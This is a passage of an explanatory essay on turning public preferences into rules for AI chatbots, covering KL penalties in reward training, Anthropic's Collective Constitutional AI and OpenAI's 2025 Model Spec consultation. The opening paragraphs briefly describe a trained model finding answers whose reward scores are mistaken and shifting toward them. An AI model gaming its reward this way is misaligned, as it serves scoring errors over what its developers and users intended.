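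The usual protection is a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the model near answers for which the reward has some support. But the penalty does not rule out large changes. If the original model gives an answer once in a million times and the trained model always gives it, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is only 1.4 points, so training would still favor the change if an error made the answer's reward 2 points higher than the rest. A larger λ would prevent this, but would also prevent the model from learning good answers that it seldom gave before.

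A reward function also scores answers that nobody has considered, and the model may find some whose scores are mistaken. People can compare these answers and developers can fit the reward again, but the model may then find others. Elections don't have this problem, because voters can only elect someone on the ballot, but a government's objective would have to cover policies that nobody has voted on.

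### Rules from 1,002 Americans

Developers can also ask people for general principles instead of inferring them from choices between answers. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became a written constitution. In training with a constitution, a language model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, replacing some human comparisons.

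The 1,002 participants roughly matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements and could add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more, but the researchers decided which ones reached a vote. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, leaving 275 statements, most of them written by the public. They removed, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which they thought a constitution could not make the model do.

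A statement needed more than a simple majority to be admitted. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 85% of each group agreed, the score was 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. This method gives a small group considerable power. If one group contained 90% of participants and 95% of them agreed, but only 60% of the other group did, overall support would be almost 92% and the score only 0.57.

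Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers admitted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They did this to make training more likely to work and the two constitutions easier to compare. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, the researchers would have excluded some of the public's principles, even with the same votes.

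The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". Nobody voted on the final list as a whole or on which principle should prevail in a conflict. The list favoured both clear answers and those least likely to injure anyone, and these aims can conflict when someone asks about poisons. During training, the outcome of such a conflict depended on which principle was used for a given comparison and how the judging model interpreted it. As in Alberta's referendum, each part had broad support, but the votes did not show how many people would have accepted the combination.

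Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from Anthropic and one from the public. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well in mathematics and language, but its answers to opinion questions matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, as its rules on impartiality encouraged. A model can therefore follow the rules people chose for it without sharing their opinions. The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

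### OpenAI's 2025 consultation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The company ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, whose views informed some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise in August 2025, for which OpenAI recruited just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

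OpenAI chose the questions and generated four answers to each, three of them meant to represent different views of how a model should respond. Each participant ranked the answers to five to twenty questions and explained the rankings. Participants did not propose or vote on rules. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

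The agreement figure doesn't clearly show that people approve of the Model Spec, because it depends on which questions OpenAI selected and how the ranking model interpreted the document. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

Researchers and a language model then looked for changes to the rules that would explain or reduce the disagreements. Many rules could fit the same rankings. Someone who ranks a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory last may object to its tone, to its length or to the model taking a side, and each objection would call for a different rule. Participants' written explanations help show which objection they had, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether they accepted the final proposals.

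OpenAI does not report a fixed level of support at which it would adopt a proposal. Its internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, technical limits and product plans, then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. The company also made the final decision when the public's preferences conflicted with its existing principles, so the exercise was a consultation rather than a vote. Keeping the final decision may be sensible where a rule could harm people outside the sample.

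OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public input. The most important gap, identified in its 2025 report, is that participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another. Someone may want a chatbot to write erotica for adults and also to protect children, but a ranking of four answers does not show how much risk to children that person would accept. Future participants could choose between answers in cases where two principles conflict, then see the rule researchers inferred from their choices and say whether they agree with it.
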